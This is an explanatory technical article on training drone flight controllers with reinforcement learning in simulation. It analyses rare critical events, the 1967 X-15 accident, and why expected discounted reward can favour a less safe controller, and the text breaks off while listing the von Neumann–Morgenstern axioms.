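# Learned flight controllers: rare critical events and the transfer from simulation to hardware

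## How a flight controller is learned in simulation

A flight controller is the program on board a drone or aircraft that turns measurements of its motion into commands for its motors or control surfaces. Engineers have traditionally written these programs by hand, using a few formulas whose constants they tune for each vehicle. Researchers now also produce them with reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. Nearly all of this training happens in a simulator, a computer model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the finished controller then flies the real vehicle.

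This method has two problems. Training maximises an average score, and a situation that arises once in thousands of flights hardly changes that average, even if it decides whether the aircraft survives. A real aircraft also responds a little differently from a simulated one and encounters situations that the simulator never produced.

### The layers of flight control

A quadrotor, the vehicle in most of this research, has four propellers that all push along the same axis of its body. To move sideways, it must first tilt by spinning some propellers faster than others. Conventional autopilots therefore use a cascade of layers, each of which computes the target for the layer below. *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, shows the usual order of these layers.

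If the drone hovers two metres west of its target, the position layer multiplies that error by a constant and commands, say, an eastward velocity of 2 metres per second. The velocity layer compares this with the current velocity and commands an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt (an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared takes about 11.5 degrees of tilt at constant height). The attitude layer compares the commanded tilt with the drone's current attitude, or orientation, and commands a rate of rotation about each of three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). The angular-rate layer compares those rates with the gyroscope's readings and computes how hard to twist the body. Finally, control allocation divides the twist and the thrust among the four motors. The velocity and rate layers are PID controllers, whose output is a weighted sum of the current error, the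 accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

The rate layer typically runs 200 to 500 times a second, according to Santoro's university lecture slides, *Control Systems for Multi-rotors*. It does not keep a drone level on its own. If a gust tips the drone by 10 degrees and the rotation then stops, the rate error is zero, so the rate layer leaves the drone tilted. The attitude layer or a human pilot has to level it.

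A neural network can replace one or more layers of this cascade. Researchers call such a network a policy, because it maps what the controller observes to what it commands. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compares policies that output a desired velocity, total thrust and rotation rates, or the thrust of each rotor. The last kind replaces the whole cascade. A policy that commands velocities relies on the conventional layers beneath it, which makes it easier to move to a real drone but limits how hard the drone can manoeuvre. In the paper's tests, the policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates coped best with changes in the vehicle and were still agile. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same output for that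 reason. Commanding the motors directly can also work, as it does on the racing drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026).

A rate controller is a good running example because it is small. In this example, a quadrotor's rate layer is a neural network that runs 250 times a second. It receives three target rotation rates from a pilot or the attitude layer and outputs four motor commands. The details come from a controller of this kind that Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues built and flew in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020).

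### States, rewards and returns

At each step $t$ the controller receives a state $s_t$, which describes the vehicle at that moment. Mysore and colleagues used 13 numbers: the error between the desired and measured rotation rates on each of the three axes, the measured rates themselves, the change in those rates since the previous step, and the four motor commands from the previous step. An earlier framework, Neuroflight, supplied only the error and its change, but the right response to an error also depends on how fast the drone is already turning. The theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real observations don't fully satisfy this assumption, since these 13 numbers omit the wind and the battery's charge, but formulas commonly use $s$ for both states and observations.

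The action $a_t$ is the policy's output, here four numbers between 0 and 1, one per motor. The firmware mixes in the pilot's throttle separately.

The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores each step. People write the reward function, and anything they leave out of it has no effect on training. Mysore and colleagues combined three scores, each between 0 and 1. The tracking score falls from 1 at no error to 0 at an error of 300 degrees per second. The power score is highest when the motors run near 34% thrust, roughly what their drone needed to hover, and the smoothness score is highest when the motor commands barely change from one step to the next. The reward is the cube root of the product of the three scores. For example, an error of 30 degrees per second on one axis gives a tracking score of 0.9, and with 0.9 for power and 0.95 for smoothness, the reward is about 0.92. They multiplied the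 scores so that the reward collapses if tracking does, however gently the motors run. In a sum, the two good scores would partly make up for the bad one.

One flight, written out as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$. Ten seconds of flight make 2,500 steps. No two flights are quite alike, because the starting state, the pilot's commands, the gusts and the sensor noise all vary. A policy therefore has a trajectory distribution: the probabilities of all the trajectories that it can produce in a given environment. Write $\rho_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy outputs action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows. Then

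$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Changing any of these factors changes the trajectory distribution. For example, the same network has a different distribution when the pilot hovers than when the pilot flies loops, and a different one in the simulator than in the air.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

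$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) trained a controller much like the running case and tried values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.99 and 250 steps a second, a reward 69 steps ahead (0.28 seconds) has half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward one second ahead has 8%. No reward exceeds 1, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}[G(\tau)]$, which is the return averaged over the trajectory distribution.

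The Q-value applies the same average to a single decision:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The Q-value of motor commands $a$ in state $s$ is the return averaged over all the ways the flight may go if the drone starts in $s$, receives $a$ for one step, and the policy flies from then on. A burst of power that stops a fast roll lowers the smoothness score in the step where it occurs, but it can still have a higher Q-value than letting the roll continue, if the roll would have spoiled the tracking score for the next half second.

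Q-values at neighbouring steps are tied together. For a policy that outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s')) \,\right],$$

so the value of this step is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step, on average. The training loop rests on this equation.

### One round of actor-critic training

Nobody can compute Q-values exactly for a flying vehicle, so actor-critic methods train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the Q-value of a given state and action. El Mabsout and colleagues used one such method, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Each round of DDPG has three parts.

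Training begins in the simulator, which puts the drone in a starting state and generates a stream of target rotation rates. At each step the policy outputs four motor commands, and the training program adds a little random noise to them so that the data also cover actions the policy would not have produced. The simulator then computes the reward and the next state, and the program stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the replay buffer. El Mabsout and colleagues tried buffers of 100,000 to 5 million transitions, which is between 7 minutes and five and a half hours of flight at 250 transitions a second.

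The program then draws a random batch from the buffer (50 to 400 records in those trials) and corrects the critic. Take a record with a reward of 0.9. Suppose the critic's estimate for the recorded state and action is 80, and its estimate for the next state, with the action that the policy would now output there, is 85. By the equation above, the first number ought to have been $0.9 + 0.99 \times 85 = 85.05$. The program adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ a little so as to shrink the squared difference,

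$$L(\phi) = \left( Q_\phi(s,a) - \left[\, r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s')) \,\right] \right)^2,$$

averaged over the batch. The marks on $\phi'$ and $\theta'$ denote slowly changing copies of the critic and the policy, which keep the target from shifting at every update. If the flight ended at this step, in a crash for instance, there is no next state and the target is the reward alone. In every other case the target is itself partly an estimate, and only the recorded rewards tie the critic to what happened in the simulator.

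The policy update uses the corrected critic. For each state in the batch the program computes which way each motor command would have to move for the critic's estimate to rise, and it shifts the policy's weights $\theta$ in that direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_\phi(s_i, \pi_\theta(s_i)),$$

where $N$ is the number of records in the batch and $\alpha$ is a small step size. This takes no new flying. It also means that the policy improves only as far as the critic is right, and that a kind of situation absent from the buffer has no direct influence on either network. The changed policy then flies again, and the round repeats.

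DDPG is an off-policy method because it reuses records from earlier versions of the policy. On-policy methods use data from the current version only. The best-known on-policy method in this field is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Mysore, Kaufmann, Chen and Bahnam and their colleagues all used. A PPO policy outputs probabilities over actions. The program flies a batch of trajectories with it, and a critic estimates the expected return at each point from the state alone. The program then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than that estimate and less likely if they turned out worse. PPO also limits each update so that, in the setting Kaufmann and colleagues used, the program gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value. Then the program discards the batch and flies a new one.

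PPO needs a lot of simulated flight because it discards data, but this matters little when simulated flight is easy to generate. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 50 simulated drones in parallel. Neither PPO nor off-policy algorithms, which reuse data, are clearly better for rate control. El Mabsout and colleagues trained standard versions of PPO, DDPG and two other off-policy algorithms for 300,000 steps each on a task that rewarded only tracking, and the average rewards all fell between 0.36 and 0.40. Their own modified DDPG reached 0.89. None of the newer PPO implementations they tried matched the results of an older one, so details of the code may matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

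Some simulators make it possible to train a policy without a critic, because differentiating through their equations of motion directly gives the direction in which to improve the policy. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained some policies this way and others with PPO.

### Why training happens in a simulator

Mysore and colleagues trained each controller for about a million steps, or 67 minutes of flight at 250 steps a second. That is a short time, but a network that starts with random weights has to lose control many times before it improves. Kaufmann and colleagues call training on the real platform impractical or even impossible. They cite one of the few projects that did learn from real flights, in which the policy kept a small quadrotor hovering for six seconds before it crashed. Sun and colleagues point out that crashes can wreck the onboard sensors and computers along with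 the airframe. Even without a crash, wide-ranging flight data are expensive and laborious to collect, and Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, add that a change to the vehicle often means collecting them again.

A simulator can also start a flight in any state. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early example, tested a simulated quadrotor from 100 random starting states, with every orientation equally likely, including upside down. The quadrotor hit the ground in 4% of trials under the learned policy and 71% under a conventional controller. Some of the starting states were unrecoverable under any controller. The same comparison on hardware would have caused about 75 crashes. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that real flights have to begin in a safe region, usually with gentle manoeuvres, so the resulting data are skewed towards gentle manoeuvres.

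Every quantity in a simulator is known. Kaufmann and colleagues gave their critic the exact deviations in mass, inertia and drag of each simulated drone, which no sensor on a real drone measures. They could do this because only the policy runs on the aircraft, while the critic, the replay buffer and the reward function are used only in training.

Mysore and colleagues froze the policy's weights, compiled the network to 12 kilobytes and built it into Betaflight, an open-source flight firmware, in place of the PID block. The rest of the firmware still read the pilot's commands, filtered the gyroscope signal and passed commands to the motors. On a 216 MHz microcontroller, the network ran about 730 times a second, or once every 1.4 milliseconds, well within the 4 milliseconds of the running case. Because its weights are frozen, the network computes the same function of its inputs throughout the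 flight.

By late 2026, learned controllers had flown several kinds of aircraft. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field flights of a fixed-wing drone under a learned attitude controller. Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Swift, another drone with a learned controller, had beaten champion-level pilots on an indoor track three years earlier. In 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that policies trained in a single simulator had flown six tasks on real quadrotors.

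## Rare critical events and the tails of a trajectory distribution

An event's rarity is its probability per unit, such as a flight or a control step. Suppose a violent gust hits a quadrotor once in 1,000 ten-minute flights. The rate controller in the running example takes 150,000 steps per flight, so the gust has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight and 1 in 150 million per step. Rarity also depends on the trajectory distribution. Fast rolls are rare in bridge inspections, but a racing pilot commands one every few seconds.

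An event is critical if the aircraft's survival or the task's success depends on how the controller handles it. Landing is critical but happens on every flight. A failed navigation light is rare but does not affect the flight. A wing breaking off is not critical in this sense, because it is fatal under any controller and so does not help an engineer choose between controllers.

A rare critical event can account for most failures. Let $E$ be the event and $F$ a failure such as a crash. Then

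$$P(F) = P(E)\,P(F \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(F \mid \text{not } E).$$

If a drone meets a violent gust in 0.1% of its flights and crashes in half of those, and crashes once in every 10,000 flights without one, it crashes about 6 times per 10,000 flights. Five of those crashes happen in the 10 flights with a violent gust. A controller that crashed in only 5% of the gusts would reduce the total to about 1.5 per 10,000, even if it flew all the other flights exactly as before.

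### A formal model of rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, gave a formal model of such events. One of their examples is a robot on rough terrain that a sudden gust rolls over. At each step the environment follows one of two sets of dynamics:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - \varepsilon(s))\, f(s' \mid s, a) + \varepsilon(s)\, g(s' \mid s).$$

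With probability $1-\varepsilon(s)$, the next state comes from the normal dynamics $f$ and depends on the action. With the small probability $\varepsilon(s)$, it comes from the rare-event distribution $g$, and the action has no effect on it.

A set of states $T$ counts as a rare-event set if it meets three conditions. No action leads into $T$ under the normal dynamics. The environment can force the system into $T$ from at least one state. Finally, the events must change the value function noticeably, which means that for some state $s$

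$$\left| V_f^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) \right| \gg 0.$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $V_f^\pi(s)$ is what that return would be if rare events never happened. Frank and colleagues added this condition, without setting a threshold, to exclude infrequent events that do not noticeably change the value estimates.

Rare events had large effects in both of their test problems. In one, the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and an average reward of 10,000, while an ordinary step earned about 1. The rare event therefore contributed roughly ten times as much to the average reward as all the ordinary steps combined. In the other, a program built a telecommunications network between ten cities, and each link failed about once in four years. If the network had only one route between any two cities, a single failure cut some cities off and led to a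 heavy penalty for undelivered traffic. With spare routes, the same failure would bring little penalty and would not meet the definition. Whether an event is significant therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment.

With a reward of 0.92 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rate controller's value in normal flight is 92. If every violent gust is fatal and rewards stop after the crash, a rate of 1 gust in 150 million steps lowers this value by about 0.00006. Such gusts destroy one drone in every 1,000 flights, yet they don't meet Frank and colleagues' condition for a rare event unless the reward function includes an enormous penalty for crashing. "Critical" therefore has to be defined directly by survival or success, not by the value function.

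Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, write of "significant rare events" and also define them by their effect on expected performance. They describe the situation through environment variables, written here as $\omega$. These are features that a robot cannot observe and that vary at random in the real world, but that a programmer can set in a simulator. If $R(\pi, \omega)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under conditions $\omega$, the expected performance is

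$$\bar{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega)}\left[R(\pi, \omega)\right].$$

In their example, a robot occasionally misjudges its position and is much nearer to an obstacle than it should be. Such errors are rare, but the penalty for a collision is so high that avoiding collisions largely determines which policy is best.

Frank and colleagues have to know in advance which events are rare and how likely they are, because their learning algorithms change those probabilities directly. Paul and colleagues need the distribution $p(\omega)$ and a set of variables that the simulator can control, but they do not need to know which values are dangerous. Their formulation also lets the danger depend on the policy's actions. For example, a position error leads to a collision only if the policy steers close to obstacles.

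However, $p(\omega)$ can combine how often an event occurs with uncertainty about a fixed fact, because Paul and colleagues allow it to cover simulator parameters that have one correct but uncertain value. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that their drone's motors are much weaker than the data sheet states, the formula treats this like a 1% chance of a gust on each flight. But the gust would affect about one flight in 100, whereas weak motors would affect either all of the drone's flights or none.

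### Unusual commands, unusual conditions and low returns

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its usual values. How far out a whole trajectory lies depends on what is measured. The measure can be based on the commands and states, such as the fastest roll in the flight, on the conditions, such as the wind, the number of working motors or the loss of a sensor, or on the return. A flight can be extreme by one of these measures and ordinary by the others, though people often speak of "the tail" as if they were the same. These examples for the rate controller show the difference.

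| Flight | Unusual command or state | Unusual condition | Low return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot eases the drone into a very fast roll, and it keeps up throughout | Yes | No | No |
| The compass fails, but the rate controller does not use it | No | Yes | No |
| The pilot reverses an ordinary roll command several times in the first half second | No | No | Yes |
| A motor fails after five seconds of hovering, and the drone tumbles and crashes | Yes | Yes | No |
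| A motor fails in the first tenth of a second, and the drone tumbles and crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The quick reversals are harmless, but they lower the return from 92 to about 80 if they keep the tracking error near 150 degrees per second for half a second and the other scores stay at their usual values. The crash after five seconds destroys the drone but lowers the return by only about 0.0003, because rewards that far ahead are discounted to almost nothing. If the return is measured from just before the motor fails, the same crash removes a large part of it. Which flights have low returns therefore depends on the moment from which the return is measured.

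Methods for handling rare events also differ in what they select. Frank and colleagues make unusual conditions more frequent in the simulator. EPOpt, which Paul and colleagues compared with their own method, randomly varies the simulator's parameters and trains on the trajectories with the lowest returns. With the reward function above, selecting by return could pick a flight with an impatient pilot over one that ended in a crash.

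### Rare events, gaps in training and gaps in the simulator

A situation that the simulator can produce may still be missing from a policy's training. If a simulator generated the violent gust at its natural rate, a training run of a million steps, like those of Mysore and colleagues, would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one. A 90% chance would require about 345 million steps, or 16 days of simulated flight. Programmers can also leave an event out by choice, for example by not switching on a simulator's setting for motor failure.

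Other situations are beyond what a simulator can represent. If it treats the airframe as perfectly rigid, no setting will produce a cracked arm that bends under load. Running it longer or changing the probabilities will not help until someone adds the missing physics. Paul and colleagues point out that no simulator models reality perfectly.

Neither kind of gap implies that the situation is rare in flight. Near the ground, a drone's propellers produce extra lift, and a simulator without this effect omits something the real drone encounters on every landing. Conversely, a simulator can make a rare event common. A programmer could add a motor failure to every tenth simulated flight without changing how often motors fail in real flight.

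### Events that the controller causes

In the mixture model, the current action affects neither the probability $\varepsilon(s)$ nor the distribution $g(s' \mid s)$. The arrival of a gust fits this assumption, since motor commands do not affect the weather. The controller can still influence how often it meets gusts, because its actions affect later states and $\varepsilon$ may vary with the state. For example, a drone may meet more gusts if the controller flies it past the corner of a tall building.

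The model fits less well once the gust has arrived. Normal dynamics never lead into $T$, so only $g$ can keep the system there, and $g$ does not depend on the action. If the model is taken literally, a drone in a half-second gust goes through 125 steps in which its motor commands have no effect on its motion within the gust. A modeller can avoid this by treating the gust as a single push, after which the normal dynamics take over. Frank and colleagues also assume that the system returns to its state before the event, which simplifies one part of their analysis. This is reasonable for a network whose broken link comes back into service, but a drone flipped by a gust does not right itself when the wind drops.

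A loss of control that the policy itself causes does not fit the model. El Mabsout and colleagues saw this in a laboratory while using real flight data to retrain the policy of a quadrotor on a light tether. Most of the commanded rotation rates were below 50 degrees per second, with an occasional command above 100. Commands that large had occurred in simulation, but as retraining went on, the policy lost control when it received them, and its tracking error grew exponentially.

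The large commands came from outside the policy, so a modeller could call them rare events. But the drone reached its uncontrolled states under the normal dynamics $f$, through its own motor commands, and the definition of $T$ excludes this case. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero would not prevent this loss of control. Its probability has to come from the full trajectory distribution $p_\pi$, which includes the policy.

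### The X-15 accident of November 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that dropped from under the wing of a B-52 bomber. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96. It was not a learned controller, because engineers wrote its rules by hand and did not train it with a reward function. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 continually adjusted its gains, the constants that multiply an error to produce a command. It raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted it to keep the loop there. A high gain suits thin air, where control surfaces have little effect. As the aircraft descends into denser air, the gain has to come down.

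The X-15's adaptive flight control system flew 65 times between December 1961 and 15 November 1967. The pilot, Michael Adams, was killed on the last flight. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the times. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, the aircraft then drifted off its heading and was 15 degrees off at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. On the way down, at 230,000 feet, it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and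 diving, but with a good chance of a safe landing. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate and failed to reduce the pitch gain as the air grew denser. By the clock times of Barshi and colleagues, the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began and less than five minutes after launch. (The biography gives 10 minutes and 35 seconds, which does not fit its other figures.)

Investigators have disagreed about what led to the spin. The accident board blamed distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo for the heading error. Barshi and colleagues hold that the arcing set off the accident. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Nobody had been required to test the experiment for flight conditions. But Barshi and colleagues agree with the biography that the MH-96 caused the final break-up.

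The arcing fits the mixture model because it came from outside the controller and did not depend on the controller's commands. The control-surface oscillation does not fit, because large commands could set it off. They could saturate the electronics and hide the smaller oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gains. The gain then rose too far, and the control surfaces swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. Since pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces, an overload in pitch also removed roll control. NASA records that pilots had briefly lost roll control this way on two other flights, and that the same problem followed the spin.

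The same failure had occurred before, but not in a dive out of a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Earlier flights had tested the controller many times, but never in that situation. Engineers knew nothing about how the X-15 behaved in a supersonic spin, and pilots had no recommended way to recover from one. In terms of tails, the arcing was an unusual condition and the spin an unusual state. The flight cannot be assigned a return, because the MH-96 had no reward function.

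### The claim about Q-values

El Mabsout and colleagues write that real-world control can produce trajectory distributions in which critical scenarios occur "only in the tails". They say this makes the expected discounted sum of rewards, and therefore the Q-value, "an inadequate measure of agent performance across important tasks". Their remedy, anchor critics, continues to use a critic from simulation while the policy learns from real flights.

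They do not specify which tail they mean. Their tethered flights had many small commands and a few large ones, which suggests they mean unusual commands and states. They also claim only that critical scenarios can be rare, so a routine critical moment such as a landing does not contradict them. But rarity alone does not show that the Q-value is inadequate. It must also be possible for two policies to survive critical scenarios at very different rates yet have nearly the same Q-values, or even for the more dangerous policy to have the higher Q-value.

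## When expected discounted reward prefers the less safe controller

The more dangerous policy can have the higher Q-value even when every Q-value is exact. An expected value weights the penalty for an event by the event's probability, and flight-control rewards often cap that penalty at a low value. Discounting further reduces the penalty's effect on the Q-values of the earlier actions that led to the event.

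### Probability times cost

Suppose an event has probability $p$ per step and reduces the reward by $K$ when it happens. It then lowers the average reward by $pK$ per step, so an event that is 1,000 times rarer needs a penalty 1,000 times as large to have the same effect.

Averaging over rare accidents is harmless if the penalty for each one is large enough to offset its rarity. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than 100 million faultless miles are good. A car that has such accidents more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, so the company should not deploy it.

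Flight rewards often cannot include such a penalty. Mysore and colleagues use a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. El Mabsout and colleagues require this range because their method divides each Q-value by its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted future reward is at most 100, so a crash can reduce it by no more than that.

### Controllers A and B

Controller A averages a reward of 0.90 per step and never loses control. Controller B averages 0.92 but loses control once in 10 flight hours, which is 9 million steps at 250 steps per second, and receives no reward afterwards. A small difference in smoothness can produce this gap in average reward. If both controllers score 0.9 for tracking and 0.9 for power in the reward of Mysore and colleagues, smoothness scores of 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B give rewards of 0.90 and about 0.92.

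With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of the two controllers in normal flight are

$$V_A = \frac{0.90}{1-0.99} = 90, \qquad V_B = \frac{0.92}{1-0.99\,(1-p)} \approx 91.999, \qquad p = \frac{1}{9{,}000{,}000}.$$

The factor $1-p$ is the chance that B keeps control at each step. B's smoother motor commands add 2 to its expected discounted reward, and its crashes subtract 0.001. Training would therefore favor B even though it would lose control in about one of every 60 ten-minute flights.

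Suppose the designers subtract a one-off penalty $K$ whenever the drone loses control. B earns 0.02 more than A at each step and flies 9 million steps between losses of control, over which it earns an extra $0.02 \times 9{,}000{,}000 = 180{,}000$. $K$ therefore has to reach about 180,000 to reverse the ranking, although no return can exceed 100. For a controller that lost control once in 100 hours, $K$ would have to reach about 1.8 million.

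The discount factor cancels out of this calculation because it reduces the extra reward and the penalty by the same proportion. It does affect the reward that B loses by crashing, which is only 92 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\gamma$ were 0.999995, the return would stretch over about 200,000 steps, or 13 minutes. B would then lose about 180,000 by crashing, and the controllers would tie without any penalty. The highest discount factor that El Mabsout and colleagues tried was 0.99.

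B still has the higher expected reward without discounting. Over a ten-minute flight, A earns 135,000 and B averages about 136,900, including flights that crash. A crash loses only the reward from the rest of that flight, and most flights don't crash.

### Crashes that follow seconds after the mistake

An outcome two seconds away is 500 steps ahead, so it is weighted by $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If an action makes a crash certain two seconds later, the loss of 92 units of future reward lowers that action's Q-value by only 0.6. A slightly higher reward before the crash can offset this reduction. For example, a drone that earns 0.92 at every step indefinitely has a value of 92, while one that earns 0.93 for two seconds and then crashes has a value of 92.4.

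Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty has to be to overcome this delay. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but leads to one whatever the controller does. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. A drone in a fast descent that full thrust can no longer stop is in the same position. Suppose that failure follows at most $H$ steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state, and that the system receives a reward of $-c$ at every step after the failure. An action that keeps the system safe then always has a higher optimal Q-value than one that dooms it, provided that

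$$c > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10-step delay requires a $c$ of about 0.11. A two-second delay requires 151, and a four-second delay about 23,000. Since the system incurs $c$ at every later step, the discounted total is 100 times as large, or about 15,000 for the two-second delay. Thomas and colleagues looked only 10 steps ahead in their experiments, which used simulated robots that had to avoid falling over.

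Their formula accounts for delay but not rarity, because they assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If an action causes a crash only when a gust happens to follow, the penalty has to be large enough to offset both the gust's low probability and the delay before the crash.

### Exact Q-values in the critical state

The Q-value distinguishes right from wrong responses more clearly once the rare event has begun. Suppose B loses control because it responds wrongly to one kind of gust, and crashes half a second later. Just after the gust hits, the right response has a Q-value of about 92 and the wrong one about 66. The rarity of gusts doesn't affect these values, because both averages start after the gust has hit.

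A controller that flew like B in calm air and responded correctly to the gust would have a value of 92, compared with 91.999 for B. With exact Q-values, choosing the best action in every state would produce this controller rather than A or B. When two controllers are otherwise equal, the safer one therefore has the higher expected reward, though the difference here is only 0.001.

Expected discounted reward and safety conflict when making a controller safer lowers its reward in ordinary flight. A controller might withstand the gust only if its motors respond sharply to every small error, which constantly lowers its smoothness score. Or the network might be too small to fly smoothly in calm air and also react sharply in a gust, because the same weights produce both behaviours. In either case, the controller with the highest expected reward may handle the rare gust badly in exchange for slightly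 better ordinary flight. El Mabsout and colleagues' claim holds only under this condition, which they do not state.

### The reward-skew derivation

El Mabsout and colleagues also give a derivation in which the best policy turns out to be no control at all. They call the cause reward skew. The reward is a weighted sum of a power reward and a tracking reward,

$$R(s,a) = w_p\left(1 - \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a_{\max}\|^2}\right) + w_d\left(1 - \frac{\|s - s^*\|}{\|s_{\max} - s^*\|}\right),$$

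where $s^*$ is the target position and orientation. The first term is highest when the motors do nothing, and the second is highest when the drone is exactly on target. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the Q-value also splits into two parts:

$$Q^\pi = w_p\, Q^\pi_{\text{power}} + w_d\, Q^\pi_{\text{track}}.$$

Suppose that nearly all the data come from a hovering drone. The drone is always close to its target, so the tracking reward is close to 1 at every step, and $Q^\pi_{\text{track}}$ is close to its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

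$$Q^\pi \approx \frac{w_d}{1-\gamma} + w_p\, Q^\pi_{\text{power}}.$$

The tracking term is now constant, so only the power term can affect which policy is optimal. That term is highest when $\|a\|^2 = 0$. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy performs no control, whereas data from a balanced mixture of states would lead to a policy that weighs power against tracking.

The derivation mistakenly treats $Q^\pi_{\text{track}}$ as a constant. It is an average over the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ produces, and it is near its maximum only for policies that hover. If a drone's motors stop, the drone falls and its tracking reward drops. The derivation therefore combines the tracking reward of a hovering drone with the power reward of one with its motors off.

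We can estimate the exact Q-values for a drone that hovers 10 metres above the ground with its motors at 34%, assuming that the tracking reward reaches zero at the ground and that there is no air resistance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and weights of 0.5 on the tracking and power rewards, hovering is worth about 94. Switching off the motors raises the power reward from 0.88 to 1, but the drone hits the ground after 1.4 seconds. The whole fall is worth about 92, slightly less than hovering.

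With weights of 0.7 for power and 0.3 for tracking, the fall is worth 94 and hovering 92, so switching off the motors is optimal. This result comes from the weights and the short discount horizon, not from the share of hover data. At $\gamma = 0.999$ with the same weights, hovering is worth about 919 and the fall at most 300.

The derivation makes sense if the critic has learned only from hover data. If the motors stop for a single step, the drone drops by less than a tenth of a millimetre, so the tracking reward hardly changes while the power reward rises at once. The lower rewards come only in the later states of the fall. If the replay buffer contains no falls, the critic has no data on those rewards, and its estimates may rise as the motor commands shrink. The update then moves the policy towards smaller commands.

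El Mabsout and colleagues observed a related problem in simulation, on a task that rewarded only tracking. One implementation of PPO learned to run the motors at their maximum whatever the command, which does nothing to control rotation. It still earned some reward because most of the commanded rates were small, and further training did not easily change this behavior. Their modified DDPG earned more than twice as much reward on the same task, so PPO had become stuck on a policy that did not have the highest expected reward.

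### The objection from expected utility

A decision theorist would blame the reward functions in these examples rather than the use of an average. If losing the drone matters so much, the designers should have set a large enough penalty for it.

The basis for this view is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to reinforcement learning. Suppose an operator has to choose between gambles, each of which gives certain probabilities to certain flights. The theorem requires the operator's preferences to satisfy four axioms:

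- Completeness: the operator can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an operator who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: an operator who prefers X to Y still does so if a coin toss may replace either one with the same third option.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

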